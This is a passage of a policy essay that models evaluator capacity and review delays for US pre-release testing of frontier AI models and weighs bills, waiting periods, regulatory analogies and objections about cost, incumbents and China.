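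The calendar holds only if an evaluator is free when the developer asks for one. In May 2026, the five leading American AI developers were all giving the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments since its creation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

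A simple model from queueing theory shows why capacity matters so much. Suppose an evaluator can complete 12 evaluations a year, or one a month on average. The average time from submission to result, in years, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both numbers are per year. With six submissions a year, that is one sixth of a year, or two months.

| Submissions a year | Average time to a result | Part spent waiting for the evaluator | No result after two months |
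|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 1 month | 37% |
| 9 | 4 months | 3 months | 61% |
| 11 | 12 months | 11 months | 85% |

In the last row, the evaluator can still handle more models than arrive, but developers wait a year on average. With so little spare time, it catches up slowly after a difficult case or a month in which three companies submit at once.

The formula assumes that submissions arrive at random, that one team evaluates them one at a time in order, that evaluation times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that these conditions last long enough for the averages to stabilise. In practice, companies could shorten the queue by booking slots months ahead, or lengthen it by hurrying to match rivals' releases. If every evaluation took exactly one month, the averages would be 1.5, 2.5 and 6.5 months. They would still rise steeply, but the longest would be about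 half what the formula gives.

With 11 submissions a year, adding a second review team of the same size would cut the average delay from 12 months to about five and a half weeks. A bipartisan House draft from June would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's centre, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

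The other way to shorten the queue is to review fewer models. GovAI counted 375 releases by four companies over eight years, or about 47 a year. If every minor version needed a review, an evaluator who could handle 12 a year would keep falling behind. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after a "substantial" modification, so the length of the queue could depend heavily on how officials define that word.

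Without a review deadline, a shortage of evaluators delays models. The American AI Security Act would set a 60-day maximum, after which a developer could release a model even if the NSA hadn't finished reviewing it. The last column of the table roughly estimates the share of models that would reach that limit without a result. The share would be somewhat lower if the agency dropped overdue cases to catch up, but a badly staffed agency would still let many models through without a completed review. Officials might also rush to meet the deadline, and some research on medicines links approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems later.

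I would expect developers to prefer the deadline and safety advocates to dislike it, but both have reason to want more evaluators.

### Ninety days before a model may help build the next one

Unlike a test, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days wouldn't directly delay a model's public release. Customers could use the model while its developer waited to use it in building later ones. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait.

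Like Anthropic's own 14-day trial, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the next model by an amount that depends on how much the new model speeds up research. It would set researchers back five to eight days if the new model made them 10 percent faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubled their speed.

A 30-day outside test would fit inside this waiting period. If the law let both start when training finished, the test wouldn't further delay the use of the model in research.

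The SAFE AI Act is more flexible. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the testing centre limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and require a certain amount of human oversight. Officials could slow research more when the danger was greater, but companies couldn't work out the delay from the text of the law, which would make it harder to plan.

### Lessons from medicines, reactors and permits

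Early contact should help at least as much with AI as it did with pipelines and roads, because overlapping the tests with development can remove the whole delay. Developers already share unreleased models with the government, so a compulsory test could build on existing contact. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be inside the company from the start and could begin work before training finished. They might become too friendly with the people they were supposed to check, but rotating staff could reduce that risk without adding any delay.

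The queue shows why funded reviewers matter, and fees from drug companies helped the FDA speed up its reviews. AI developers could easily afford similar fees. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to the Associated Press. That is about 800 times the yearly budget in the House draft. But fees from a handful of companies would give each of them some influence over the agency, which is a reason to set the amount in law rather than negotiate it. Even with funding, good evaluators may be reluctant to join an agency like the testing centre, where the director hired in April lost the job within days, according to the Associated Press.

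Current American practice is weakest in publishing its criteria. The White House finalised its review framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The threshold that decides which models count is classified, according to ML Strategies. Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass, and a description of a cyberattack test might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which risks it tests for, what documents it needs and what kind of result would stop a release. Medical device makers seem to have got through approval faster once the FDA published this kind of guidance.

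The EU had the same problem with its AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, while the technical standards telling companies how to comply were still unfinished. These duties concern particular uses rather than frontier models, but the case suggests that legislators should allow time to write tests. The postponement spared companies a deadline they might not have known how to meet, but it also delayed protection for the public. The same trade-off may explain why most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. Hashim calls that "a very, very long wait", and by then developers may have replaced today's models several times.

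The lesson about stable rules only partly applies to AI. Changing requirements badly disrupted work on half-built reactors, but few people would want AI tests to stay the same for ten years. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, and that companies should try imperfect practices early and revise them often instead of waiting for it.

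Both ideas can work if the tests are revised between models. An evaluator could fix the list of tests when a model's review begins and use any new ones on the next model. Delaying new tests this way is much less risky than it would be for a reactor, which may run for decades under the old rules, because the next AI model is usually only months away. Newly discovered dangers that can't wait would need an exception, but it would have to be narrow, or developers again couldn't predict which tests they would face.

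### Where the comparison with other industries fails

A month's delay matters more for an AI model than for a medicine. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Another 30 days would add about 1 percent to that. For a developer that releases a model every two months, 30 days is half the time between models. Three weeks wasted by a sloppy procedure would hardly matter at the FDA but could be the main drawback of an AI law.

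Models also change after release. A developer may retrain a chatbot or connect it to new tools that let it do more, whereas a pill still contains the molecule that the FDA approved. If such changes are exempt from review, companies could submit a less capable version and add capabilities later, but requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the reviewers.

On the other hand, a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers, which makes a short test before release more defensible if someone keeps monitoring the model afterwards. But nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded. The US review exempts open-source models, according to the Axios report that The Blaze relays. Officials may have thought these models were less capable than closed ones, but if one turned out to be dangerous, a test before release would have been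 the last chance to stop it.

The science of testing is also less developed for AI than for medicine. Doctors learn more about a stent from a longer trial because it follows more patients. An extra month of testing an AI model is useful only if the evaluators have good tests to run, and a clean result may only mean that they didn't know what to look for. This makes a long compulsory test harder to justify today than a long drug trial. It also makes evidence from disclosure more valuable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future laws, but adds that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and get enough information about serious incidents.

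Only a few companies would have to comply. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. In September, three senators were drafting another bill for the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that named just three American companies with such models: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could get to know each company's methods, and small firms would avoid the paperwork. But a single slow decision could change which company has the best model on the market. Researchers will also struggle to measure the effects, because they won't have the thousands of cases they had with forest permits.

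Finally, an AI developer can use an unreleased model in its own research, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a medicine awaiting approval. A law that delays only public release therefore sets the developer back less than it seems to, but it doesn't cover the risks of using the model inside the company. The SAFE AI Act would cover those risks by requiring tests before internal use, but every day of delay would then also keep the model out of the developer's research.

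### Paperwork, big companies and China

The most common objection is that the rules burden a young industry with too much paperwork. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* describes a "regulatory briar patch" of state and local laws. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier warned that state laws could stall AI development and deprive Americans of its benefits.

Much of the criticism that AI laws are inconsistent concerns laws on how people use AI rather than frontier laws, and even the laws on use may be more consistent than critics suggest. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined the state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus. CSIS found the same for frontier models, where the main American and international frameworks all require companies to write and publish a safety plan, assess risks and take steps to reduce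 them. But the frameworks differ in which models and harms they cover, so a company can't always use the same document to comply with all of them.

Even where the documents differ, three people can write three reports at the same time, so the work doesn't take three times as long as one report. Duplicate rules therefore mostly add cost rather than delay, and the companies affected can afford it. Conflicting rules would be worse, because a developer might have to build different versions of a model.

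Congress could replace the state laws with one national standard. The original Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill's safety framework the best federal one yet but thought the bill was harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. The newer MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

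Others object that the rules would protect the biggest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues in a quote published by Freedom Bunker that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. High thresholds partly address this, since a start-up below $500 million in revenue wouldn't have to comply with Anthropic's version. But they don't help a company that is about to cross the threshold and catch up with the leaders, and competition matters most at that point. A slow queue would probably also hurt such a company more than a rival that can earn income from its older models while it waits.

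A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced AI system without complying with its requirements. A company that skipped a 30-day wait would then owe at least $30 million. A rich company might pay that rather than wait if officials sought only the minimum fine.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. In his June essay, Amodei does ask for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would also limit the power to block models to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. But Le Pogam's criticism does apply to the present system, in which officials decide customer by customer under unpublished criteria and could favour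 one company over another without anyone being able to prove it. A published law with a right to go to court would limit that power better than the voluntary arrangement does.

Competition with China is the most serious objection to long waits. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 30-day test before release shortens the lead in publicly available models by a month, and this loss doesn't add up over successive releases. The test needn't slow American research, because the developer can keep using the model internally.

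A wait before internal use could cause more delay. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-to-90-day wait would set research back by 30 to 45 days. American companies that trained two generations of models a year would then fall 60 to 90 days further behind their previous course each year. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month American lead would be gone in two to three years. If each model sped up research by only 10 percent, the same lead would last more than ten years.

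This calculation is a good reason to review a waiting period regularly and to be careful about extending it, but not to oppose a month of testing. The Blaze argues that a pause also gives China more time to steal American technology, but a thief who took a model's weights would gain far more than a month. Amodei's proposal would require developers to protect their weights, and nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared include security measures, so these rules may protect the American lead more than a short test reduces it.
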